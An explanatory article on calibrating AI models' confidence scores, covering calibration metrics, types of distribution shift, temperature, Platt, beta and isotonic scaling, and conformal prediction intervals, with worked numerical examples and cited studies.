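# When post hoc recalibration of model uncertainty fails under capability or distribution change

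## What is calibration, and what can change after it is measured?

Many AI systems attach a probability to their outputs. A language model might give an answer with 90% confidence, and a content filter might rate a message as 3% likely to be harmful. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and observed frequencies. A calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and about 60% of the time when its confidence is 60%. Many models are poorly calibrated, so developers often adjust their probabilities after training with a simple formula, which is called post hoc recalibration. Developers fit the formula on examples with known answers, taken from one model and one mix of tasks, then apply it to later cases, which may come from a different mix or a newer model.

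Confidence is the probability that a model, or another system scoring its work, assigns to an answer or judgment being correct. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, states a confidence of 0.9 each time, and gets 800 right. Its accuracy is 0.8, so it is overconfident by 0.1. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap across eleven language models tested on six question sets, with an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%.

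Miscalibration can be detected only over many answers. The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting, where an 80% forecast of rain can be tested only over a long run of such forecasts, because a single dry day is consistent with it. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), defines calibration formally. Let S be the score and let Y equal 1 when the event happens. The scorer is calibrated if P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s for every value s that it gives.

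### Logits and log-odds

A neural network that chooses among options first computes a logit for each one, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two options, the probabilities depend only on the first logit minus the second. This difference equals the log-odds of the first option, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 2.20 at 0.9 and about 4.60 at 0.99.

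Corrections often use the log-odds scale because any number on it converts back into a valid probability. In the example, dividing 2.20 by 1.585 gives 1.39, the log-odds of 0.8, which removes the overconfidence. This is temperature scaling with a temperature of 1.585. Platt scaling also adds a constant. Neither method needs the network's logits, because log-odds can be computed from a probability in the model's written answer.

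### The measures, and what each one misses

A reliability diagram shows calibration most fully. To draw one, an analyst sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, then plots the share correct in each bin against the bin's mean confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts (53%) that gave a chance between 40% and 49%, so that point is above the diagonal, and the forecaster slightly underestimated the chance of rain in that range. The diagram's main weakness is that its shape depends on the choice of bins. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, warns that a few wide bins hide the pattern, while many narrow ones leave some nearly empty and make the plot jagged.

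Most studies report single numbers instead. Four imaginary scorers show how these numbers differ. Each rates the same 1,000 answers. Of these, 800 are correct, with 475 of the first 500 and 325 of the second 500.

| Scorer | Stated confidence | Signed overconfidence | ECE, ten bins | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on every answer | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.170 | 0.545 | 0.50 |
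| B | 0.8 on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.95 on the first half, 0.65 on the second | 0 | 0 | 0.138 | 0.423 | 0.73 |
| D | 0.85 on the first half, 0.75 on the second | 0 | 0.10 | 0.148 | 0.461 | 0.73 |

Signed overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy. It gives the direction of the error, but errors in opposite directions cancel. Scorer D's confidence is 10 points too low on the first half and 10 points too high on the second, so its signed overconfidence is zero.

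Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents that cancelling between bins by averaging the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. As Michael and colleagues point out, ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so they report signed overconfidence beside it. ECE also still depends on the choice of bins. With two bins instead of ten, both of D's values fall in the upper bin, their errors cancel, and D's ECE drops from 0.10 to 0. ECE can never be smaller than the absolute value of signed overconfidence on the same answers, which is useful for checking published figures.

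The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Brier's original version is twice as large for two-outcome questions, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the scorer gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. If scorer A had said 0.99 throughout instead of 0.9, its Brier score would have risen from 0.170 to 0.196 and its log loss from 0.545 to 0.929. A single error at a stated probability of 1 makes log loss infinite, and a few mislabelled examples can dominate it.

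Both rules measure more than calibration. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces the standard decomposition to Murphy's 1973 work. In the two-part version that Silva Filho and colleagues use, the score is the sum of a calibration loss and a refinement loss. The refinement loss remains even after perfect recalibration, because cases with different outcomes still share a predicted value. Scorer A's Brier score of 0.170 is the sum of a calibration loss of 0.010, which is the square of its 0.1 error, and a refinement loss of 0.160. Recalibration can remove the calibration loss, but it cannot separate answers to which the scorer gave the same number. A good Brier score is therefore weak evidence of calibration. D is miscalibrated and B is not, yet D beats B on both rules. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) makes the same point about complex models, whose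 low loss may reflect high accuracy, and adds that different scoring rules can rank the same models differently.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. C and D order the answers identically, so both have an AUROC of 0.73, although only C is calibrated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, state the general rule that no strictly increasing transformation of a score changes its AUROC. A model's AUROC can therefore stay the same on new tasks while its probabilities become unusable.

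Scorer B is the standard example of why calibration alone is not enough. It assigns every answer the base rate, the overall share of correct answers, so it is perfectly calibrated. But someone who wants to accept only answers that are at least 90% likely to be right can't use B to find them, whereas C picks out 500 answers of which 95% are correct. For this reason, Afrin and Shihab treat the Brier score and log loss as their main outcomes and ECE as a secondary check.

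### What a calibration result belongs to

A model is well calibrated only relative to a distribution, the population of cases from which the test examples came. Afrin and Shihab, who study language models that grade answers, call calibration "local to a distribution, not an intrinsic property of the judge". For example, Scorer B would be 30 points overconfident on a set of answers of which half are correct, without any change in B.

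Calibration also depends on how confidence is elicited. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared two common methods, asking a model to state a probability in words and reading the probability that the network assigns to the words of its answer (the geometric mean over tokens, the pieces into which models split text). For the second method, Kim and Kang kept each answer and its correctness label fixed and varied only the text before the answer, across five open models and four question sets. Mean confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set with the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 with the original prompt. Mean AUROC also rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the prompt changed the ranking of the answers as well as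 the level of the scores. A recalibration formula fitted under one prompt did not carry over to the other.

The model can also change, and a more accurate replacement may not be better calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which popularized temperature scaling, reported that neural networks had become less calibrated even as their error rates fell.

The same model can behave differently under different settings. Many current language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can choose how much. The evidence on how this affects confidence is mixed. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that longer reasoning made models more overconfident on questions about climate and health. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions in one domain that models got wrong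 at every reasoning level. Between the low and high settings, ECE on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Anthropic's Claude. But *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found no significant overall trend with reasoning effort, and the models that showed an effect moved in different directions.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, usefully express calibration error as a function of the reasoning budget, the number of tokens a model may spend before answering. Their measurements are weak evidence, because they used 47 trick questions and tested only one small model across budgets. The figures also conflict. The paper reports an expected calibration error as low as 0.015 and a signed gap above 0.25 at every budget, which cannot both be true of the same answers. It seems safe to conclude only that the reasoning setting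 can affect calibration and that its effect has to be measured for each model.

### Three kinds of shift

Developers fit a correction in the source setting and use it in the target setting. Between the two, there may be changes in the inputs, the base rate, the meaning of a given score, the model, or the configuration it runs under. Statisticians classify the first three changes by which probabilities stay fixed. Here, X denotes the input and Y denotes the label, which may be "correct", "harmful" or a diagnosis.

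Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input, stays fixed. For example, a model might answer 90% of arithmetic questions and 60% of geometry questions correctly, while stating 0.8 confidence on all of them. If the source data has two arithmetic questions for every geometry question, the model's accuracy is 80% and it is calibrated. If the proportions are reversed, its accuracy drops to 70%, although its accuracy on each subject is unchanged.

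Label shift is a change in how common each label is while P(X | Y), the distribution of inputs for each label, stays fixed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still in use during a winter outbreak. Diseases cause symptoms, so pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both seasons, but a patient with a suspicious X-ray is more likely to have it during the outbreak. If 100 of 100,000 patients in August have pneumonia, and a pattern shows up in 10 of the sick and 90 of the healthy, a patient with the pattern has a 10% chance of pneumonia. If the disease becomes ten times as common, about 100 sick and 89 healthy patients show the pattern, and the chance rises to 53%. A detector that still outputs 10% is then underconfident about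 the disease.

Conditional shift is a change in the chance of a label given the same input or score. Label shift causes a restricted form of it that follows from the new base rates, but in general the chance can change in any way. Suppose a company's reviewers judge 70% of messages asking for a stranger's home address to be violations, and the figure rises to 95% after the company tightens its policy. A filter that gave these messages a score of 0.7 will still do so, but that score is now too low. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), which calls this concept shift, describes it as the hardest kind of shift because nothing in the learning procedure can guard against arbitrary changes in how labels relate to inputs.

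The words "or score" in that definition matter for recalibration because a correction such as temperature scaling uses only the score S, so it depends on P(Y | S) staying the same. A stable P(Y | X) does not guarantee this. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) discusses how covariate shift in the inputs can stop being covariate shift once a transformation has reduced them to something simpler. The arithmetic and geometry example is pure covariate shift in terms of the inputs, but it is a conditional shift in terms of the score, because the chance of being right at 0.8 has fallen from 80% to 70%. If the model had assigned 0.9 to arithmetic and 0.6 to geometry, it would have stayed calibrated under any mix of the two. A new model or a longer reasoning budget can also change P(Y | S) when the questions stay the same, because a score of 0.9 may then correspond to a different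 accuracy than before.

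## How do temperature scaling and other probability corrections work?

A post hoc correction is a function g that turns a score s into a new probability g(s). Methods differ mainly in which functions they allow. Temperature scaling fits one parameter, Platt scaling fits two, and beta calibration fits three, while isotonic regression can fit any curve that never decreases.

### Temperature scaling

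Guo and colleagues brought temperature scaling to neural networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The procedure has five steps:

1. Hold out labelled cases that the model did not see in training.
2. Run the model on them and record its logits.
3. Find the temperature T that gives the lowest average log loss on these cases.
4. Freeze T.
5. For each new case, divide the logits by T and apply the softmax function as usual.

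The temperature is fitted on held-out examples because one fitted on the training examples would correct very little. Large networks get nearly all of their training examples right, so high confidence looks justified there. Guo and colleagues suggest that this also leads to overconfidence, because a network that already classifies almost every training example correctly can lower its training loss further by raising its confidence.

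A confidence of 0.95 has log-odds of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94. Dividing this by T = 2 gives 1.47, which converts back to a confidence of 0.81. The same temperature turns 0.99 into 0.91 and 0.8 into 0.67, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. With three options and logits of 4, 2 and 1, it changes the probabilities from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. A developer who can see only the probabilities can raise each one to the power 1/T and rescale them to sum to 1. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this gives exactly the same result.

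To see how the third step picks T, suppose a model states 0.95 on every held-out answer and gets 80% of them right. The log loss is 0.640 at T = 1, 0.501 at T = 2 and 0.515 at T = 3. Its minimum is 0.500 at T = 2.12, which turns 0.95 into 0.80, matching the accuracy. Real answers come with many different confidences, and the same T applies to all of them. The search is still easy because the log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so any local minimum is also the global one. Guo and colleagues found T in about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second.

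The search fails if the held-out set contains no errors. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the fitted correction makes the model completely certain. A model with 99% accuracy has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 held-out cases. One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1, so the correction can never raise confidence.

Temperature scaling also cannot move a probability across 0.5. If a model's confidence is 0.9 on hard questions but only 30% of its answers are correct, dividing the log-odds by a temperature can lower the confidence towards 0.5 but never to 0.3.

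Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea of using temperature for calibration to the statistician David Cox, although Guo and colleagues knew of no use earlier than their own. In 1958 Cox proposed testing a forecaster's calibration by fitting a multiplier to their log-odds. A multiplier of 1 is consistent with good calibration, and one below 1 means the probabilities "vary too much".

Users of language models know temperature as a setting, chosen by hand, that makes generated text more or less varied. A recalibration temperature is instead fitted to labelled data and changes the reported probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, scale the model's logits for the letters A to D, but they warn that a temperature fitted on one dataset often works poorly on another.

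### Platt scaling and beta calibration

With z for the log-odds of the score, a for the slope and b for the constant, the formula for Platt scaling is:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b))).

John Platt introduced the method in 1999 for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose scores are not probabilities. Fitting a and b is ordinary logistic regression with one input. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, temperature scaling for two classes is the special case with b = 0 and a = 1/T.

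The constant is most useful for rare events. Temperature scaling pulls every probability towards 0.5, but a filter with no information about a message should output the base rate, which might be 3%. With a slope of 0.5 on the log-odds and a constant of −1.74, Platt scaling leaves 0.03 unchanged and lowers 0.95 to 0.43. Temperature scaling with the same slope lowers 0.95 only to 0.81. Platt scaling has therefore changed the most likely label from "harmful" to "harmless", which temperature scaling can never do. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among corrections that are linear in the logits, temperature scaling is the only one that always preserves the most likely label.

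The Platt formula is exactly right when the scores of positive and negative cases follow normal distributions with means m₁ and m₀, respectively, and the same variance v. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a case is positive, given its score, equal the log of the ratio of the two densities plus a constant for the base rate. The squared terms cancel because the variances are equal, leaving a straight line in the score with slope (m₁ − m₀)/v, which is the form that Platt scaling fits.

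Some software applies the same formula to the raw probability s instead of its log-odds. That version cannot reproduce the identity function, so it distorts scores that were already calibrated. For example, a slope of 6 and a constant of −3 leave 0.5 unchanged but turn 0.8 into 0.86 and 0.99 into 0.95. *Beta calibration* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) reports real cases of this. On one set of satellite images, the correction raised a classifier's log loss from 0.041 to 0.053.

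Their alternative assumes that the scores in each class follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. The same use of Bayes' rule then gives a formula with three parameters:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a ln s − b ln(1 − s) + c))).

Fitting it again uses logistic regression, with ln s and −ln(1 − s) as the two inputs. Neither a nor b may be negative, so that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Setting a = b gives Platt scaling on the log-odds, and setting a = b = 1 and c = 0 leaves every score unchanged. Separate values for a and b let the correction adjust high and low scores by different amounts. With a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = 0, a score of 0.95 stays at 0.95 while 0.05 rises to 0.19. This would suit a filter whose high scores are reliable but whose low scores understate the chance that a message is harmful.

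Kull and colleagues tested beta calibration on 41 small and medium-sized datasets. Among their classifiers were two versions of AdaBoost, which combines many weak rules. On the version that pushes scores towards 0 and 1, beta calibration had the best average rank by log loss, at 1.27 among four options, followed by the logistic correction on raw scores (2.41), isotonic regression (3.12) and no correction (3.20). On the version that pulls scores towards 0.5, beta calibration had no significant advantage over the logistic correction, which fits that kind of distortion reasonably well.

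### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression doesn't use a fixed formula and assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. Zadrozny and Elkan introduced it as a correction for classifiers in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates* (2002). The method finds the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error on the held-out cases.

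The usual algorithm sorts the cases by score and gives each one its own outcome, 1 or 0, as a provisional probability. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, the algorithm merges the two into a block and gives every case in the block their average outcome. It repeats this until the values never fall. Take six cases with scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The second case's 1 is higher than the third's 0, so the two merge into a block with value 1/2. This is still above the fourth case's 0, so the fourth joins the block and the value drops to 1/3. The result is a staircase with values of 0 for the first case, 1/3 for the next three and 1 for the last two.

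In this example, isotonic regression assigns a probability of 1 to any score of 0.8 or more, based on only the two highest-scoring cases. If a later case with such a score is negative, the log loss is infinite. More held-out data makes this less likely, but the ends of the scale can remain a problem even in large samples.

### Parameters, data and overfitting

A correction with few parameters needs less data but can fit fewer shapes of error. Even the estimate of a single parameter is uncertain in a small sample. In the earlier example of a model that states 0.95 and is right 80% of the time, accuracy measured on 100 held-out answers has a standard error of 4 percentage points. An observed accuracy of 76% would give a temperature of about 2.6, and one of 84% would give about 1.8. With 1,000 answers, the corresponding range narrows to about 2.0–2.2.

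Extra parameters are most harmful when there are many classes. Matrix scaling extends Platt scaling to K classes by multiplying the vector of logits by a full K × K matrix and adding a constant for each class. Guo and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, where they had to fit its 10,100 parameters to 5,000 held-out images. A 110-layer network began with an ECE of 16.5%. Temperature scaling reduced this to 1.3% and isotonic regression to 5.0%, but matrix scaling increased it to 25.5%. They also tried fitting a separate multiplier for each class. The multipliers were almost equal, which suggests that the networks were overconfident by nearly the same factor in every class. Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, held-out and test cases came from the same distribution.

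### Why a correction leaves the ranking unchanged

As stated earlier, strictly increasing transformations preserve AUROC, because AUROC depends only on whether each positive case scores higher than, lower than, or the same as each negative case. If g is strictly increasing, then s > t implies g(s) > g(t), and tied scores stay tied. Applying g to every score therefore leaves all these comparisons, and so AUROC, unchanged.

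The proof covers temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a positive slope, and beta calibration as long as a and b are not both zero. It also shows that flagging every case with an old score above t selects the same cases as flagging every case with a new score above g(t). So if a detector misses 20% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%, no such correction can improve that trade-off.

Isotonic regression is an exception because it creates ties. In the six-case example, AUROC rises from 0.78 to 0.89 on the held-out cases. The rise is an artefact, because the algorithm merged exactly the cases that were in the wrong order. On new data, the ties can just as easily erase correct distinctions.

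Another exception arises with three or more options. Temperature scaling preserves the order of the options within each question, but it can change which of two questions has the more confident answer. Suppose a model gives the options of one question probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and those of another 0.51, 0.489 and 0.001. At T = 2, the top probabilities become 0.46 and 0.49, so the second answer is now the more confident one. The AUROC of a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions may therefore change slightly after temperature scaling. It stays the same if the developer scales the log-odds of the top probability instead. Corrections that use the input as well as the score, such as a separate temperature for each subject, can also reorder cases.

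### Where the number itself matters

Recalibrating scores with a strictly increasing function preserves their order, so someone who reviews only the 100 most suspicious messages will see the same ones. Recalibration matters when a decision uses the probability itself. *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates* gives two main examples, weighing the consequences of different errors and combining a score with other information.

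Suppose that reviewing a message costs $5 and letting a harmful one through costs $100. Review is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 5%. A filter gives each of 1,000 messages a 2% probability of harm, which implies an expected cost of $2 per message, so they are all let through. But if the filter's log-odds are twice as large as they should be, the true probability is 12.5%. Letting the messages through then costs about $12,500, while reviewing them costs $5,000. Halving the log-odds moves all 1,000 above the threshold without changing how the filter ranks messages.

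Combining scores works in a similar way. Suppose half of all cases are harmful and two scorers make independent errors. The log-odds of harm given both scores are then the sum of their log-odds. If one scorer gives a case 0.95 and the other gives it 0.10, the combined probability is 0.68. If the first scorer's log-odds are twice as large as they should be, its 0.95 should be 0.81, and the combined probability falls to 0.33. Recalibration can also improve the ranking here. It doesn't change how each scorer orders cases on its own, but it changes each scorer's weight in the sum, which can change the order of the combined scores.

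### How the corrections compare when source and target match

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of these methods. It uses existing models' predictions on tabular and image data, organised into seven groups with a total of 1,791 experiments, each pairing one model with one dataset. It fits every correction on a dataset's held-out predictions and measures it on the same dataset's test predictions, so the results describe the favourable case where source and target match.

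Their main measure is the fall in the Brier score after correction. A correction can never reduce the refinement loss, so any fall must come from better calibration. The Brier score also penalizes a correction that blurs useful distinctions between cases, while ECE does not penalize that loss. In 832 two-class experiments with classical models, sorting scores into ten equally full bins and replacing each score with its bin's average improved ECE the most of all 19 corrections. The same method had the worst Brier score, worse even than no correction.

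The table gives the average fall in the Brier score for two-class problems, multiplied by 100.

| Correction | Fitted parameters | Classical models, tables (832) | Newer models, tables (314) | Image models (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 2.81 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 |
| Platt formula on raw probabilities | 2 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.08 |
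| Beta calibration | 3 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.17 |
| Isotonic regression | varies with the data | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 |

The results differ more between columns than between most methods. Correction helped the image models a great deal. On tabular data the average gains were small, and their 95% intervals include zero because the results varied so much between datasets. Berta and colleagues therefore also report win rates, the share of rival methods (including the uncorrected model) that a method beats in an average experiment. For classical models on tabular data, the best methods had win rates of only about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for the uncorrected model. For image models, Platt scaling on the log-odds exceeded 0.8, while the uncorrected model was below 0.2.

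Across the three groups, the best methods were Platt scaling on the log-odds, beta calibration and quadratic scaling, which adds a squared log-odds term to the Platt formula. Quadratic scaling is Berta and colleagues' own method, but the other two did almost as well, so the case for smooth formulas with two or three parameters does not depend on it. Isotonic regression again did poorly at extreme probabilities. In all three groups, it lowered the average Brier score but raised the average log loss, by 0.16 for the classical models.

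With more classes, the number of parameters mattered more. On image datasets with several classes, temperature scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.041, while matrix scaling without safeguards against overfitting raised it by 0.105. A version of matrix scaling with strong penalties on its extra parameters, also by Berta and colleagues, lowered it the most, by 0.052. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, full matrix scaling would have needed about a million parameters and was too slow to run. The best method there averaged the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled ones and a uniform distribution. Methods that corrected each class separately all made the Brier score worse.

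Some models needed no correction. For newer models on tabular data with several classes, the best method lowered the Brier score by only 0.0003, and temperature scaling raised it slightly. The benchmark used each method's default settings, so careful tuning might change how the methods rank. It also doesn't include language models, which Berta and colleagues leave to future work.

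## How do conformal prediction and interval inflation widen uncertainty?

The corrections described so far change the probability attached to a single answer. When the answer is a number, such as the share of adults with diabetes, a model can give an interval instead. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value lies inside the interval, so 95% intervals should have 95% coverage. If coverage is too low, the simplest remedy is interval inflation, which multiplies the width of every interval by the same factor. Conformal prediction uses errors on labelled examples to determine how much to widen the intervals, and it guarantees a minimum average coverage under one assumption about the data.

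### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, sets aside some labelled cases for calibration. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a procedure that amounts to these steps:

1. Choose a score that is larger when a prediction fits the true value worse. For numbers, this can be the absolute error |y − ŷ|, where ŷ is the prediction and y is the true value.
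2. Compute the score on each of n calibration cases.
3. Choose the acceptable miss rate α, which is 0.05 for 95% coverage.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is q.
5. For a new case, include every value whose score would be at most q. With absolute errors, the interval runs from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

Suppose a model's errors on nine calibration questions are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 15 percentage points. For 80% coverage, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth smallest error, 9, and a new estimate of 40% gets an interval from 31% to 49%. For 90% coverage, the position is 9, so q is 15 and the interval runs from 25% to 55%. For 95% coverage, the position rounds up to 10, but there are only nine errors, so the method sets q to infinity and the interval includes every possible value. A finite 95% interval needs at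 least 19 calibration cases, and a finite 99% interval needs at least 99.

The same steps work when a model chooses among options. The score can be one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct option. If q is 0.85, the method returns every option with a probability of at least 0.15, so an easy question may get one option and a hard one several.

As with temperature scaling, the model must not have been trained on the calibration cases. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) warn in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* that intervals based on training errors can contain the true value far less often than intended.

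### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the calibration cases together with the new case would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed population satisfy this assumption.

If the cases are exchangeable, the new case's score is equally likely to take any position when all n + 1 scores are sorted. The example has ten positions, and the new error is at most q = 9 whenever it takes one of the first eight, so the chance of coverage is 8/10, as requested. In general, the chance is the position from step 4 divided by n + 1, which is never below 1 − α. Without ties, it exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

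This argument doesn't require an accurate model, normally distributed errors, or even a sensible score. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that a score of random noise would also give valid coverage, although the resulting sets would be useless. Correct coverage alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's uncertainty estimates are good, and the width of the intervals matters just as much.

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied nine conformal methods to language models that rate text, and interval width was a serious problem. On four reasoning datasets of about 200 examples each, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, one standard method covered 95–97% of the human ratings, but its intervals averaged 3.0 to 3.8 points wide on a 1-to-5 scale. Another method gave intervals of 1.4 to 2.5 points but covered 69–79% of the ratings. These figures are averages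 over 30 random splits, so chance can't explain such a large shortfall in the second method's coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates advise treating such gaps as a sign of a problem in the implementation.

Exchangeability fails if the new cases are harder than the calibration cases, or if a different model produces the answers. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) found that changing the numerical precision or sampling temperature can also break it, even when the model and task stay the same. Weighted and adaptive versions of conformal prediction are designed to restore coverage under some kinds of shift.

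The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, so the true coverage with one particular set can be somewhat higher or lower than the target. Angelopoulos and Bates report that with 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, it is typically between 88% and 92%. Small sets are much less reliable. With 30 cases and a 95% target, q is the largest of the 30 scores, and Angelopoulos and Bates's formula implies a 21% chance that the true coverage is below 95% and a 4% chance that it is below 90%.

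### From stated widths to a fitted factor

Using absolute errors gives every new case an interval of the same width. That ignores any information the model has about which of its estimates are uncertain. The usual solution is to divide each error by the model's own measure of uncertainty before sorting. If h is half the width of the stated interval, the score and the corrected interval are:

score = |y − ŷ| / h

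corrected interval = ŷ − qh to ŷ + qh

If the estimate is at the centre of the stated interval, this is the same as interval inflation by a factor of q. Suppose a model is wrong by 6 on two questions, with half-widths of 2 and 12. Dividing each error by its half-width gives scores of 3 and 0.5. If q is 3, the ±2 interval becomes ±6 and the ±12 interval becomes ±36. A q below 1 narrows the intervals, which is the right correction for an underconfident model.

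Like temperature scaling, interval inflation applies the same fitted number to every prediction, so it keeps the order of the widths. If the model's worst estimates have narrower intervals than its better ones, they still will after inflation.

The studies below use two variants. Some researchers divide the error by the full width of the interval instead of half of it, so their q is half as large for the same data and the corrected interval is 2q times as wide as the original. Others move both ends outward by a constant, using the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval as the score. On a logarithmic scale, this divides the lower end and multiplies the upper end by the same factor in ordinary units. If the constant is one power of ten, an interval from 1,000 to 100,000 becomes 100 to 1,000,000.

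### Average coverage and coverage for each input

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over cases, so coverage can be much lower for some cases than for others. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, as long as coverage for older patients is high enough to compensate.

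A stronger requirement is 95% coverage for every possible input. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that, without further assumptions, any method guaranteeing this for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, except inputs that have a positive probability of occurring exactly. This is because inputs described by continuous measurements almost never repeat, so the calibration data contains no case exactly like the new one. Unless the developer assumes that similar inputs have similar outcomes, the outcome at that exact input could be anything, and only an unlimited interval is safe.

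One compromise is to require 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Misses then affect at most 0.5% of the population, so even if they all fall within a single group of 10%, that group's miss rate is 5%. However, this makes the intervals very wide for everyone. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it must guarantee coverage for every group of that size, including arbitrary collections of dissimilar people.

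The task becomes feasible when the developer names the groups in advance. The simplest approach is to run the conformal procedure separately in each group, which requires enough calibration cases in each. Angelopoulos and Bates also recommend checking the lowest coverage in any group, because average coverage can be good even when one group's coverage is poor.

Dividing by a measure of uncertainty reduces differences between inputs but doesn't remove them. *Regression Trees for Fast and Adaptive Prediction Intervals* (2024) uses simulated data to show a failure in which the average size of the error is the same for every input but its quantiles differ.

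For example, suppose a model's error is always 1 on half of the questions. On the other half, it is 0 in nine cases out of ten and 10 in the tenth. The average error is 1 in both halves, so a model that correctly reports its average error gives the same uncertainty for every question. Intervals of ±1 then reach 95% coverage overall, but they cover every case in the first half and only 90% in the second.

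### Language models' intervals before and after correction

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models 400 questions about population statistics and requested a 95% interval with each estimate. For one question, the models estimated what percentage of people in Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. Others concerned American health surveys, national rates of conditions such as diabetes, and salaries. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data so the models could not just recall a published figure. The intervals contained the true value only 9–44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

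The researchers then applied split conformal prediction separately to each combination of model, effort level and dataset, using 30% of the answers for calibration and the rest for testing. Coverage rose close to 95% for most combinations.

The intervals had to become very wide. Hobor and colleagues report that q was typically between 2 and 5, and describe this as a two- to fivefold widening. But they divided errors by the full width of the interval, so under their formula the corrected interval extends q full widths on each side of the estimate, making it 4 to 10 times as wide as the original. Suppose a model estimates 18%, with an interval from 15% to 21%. A q of 2 widens this to 6–30%, and a q of 5 widens it to 0–48%, with negative values cut off.

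The factors are also imprecise because each dataset had only 100 questions, which left at most 30 answers for calibration. With 30 answers, the worst score alone sets the width of every interval in the group. Some groups were smaller because models declined to answer or gave unusable replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the questions, leaving roughly 22 calibration answers per dataset. The paper flags groups with fewer than 15 answers, but a finite 95% quantile needs at least 19. With 15, even the largest score gives an expected coverage of only 15/16, or about 94%.

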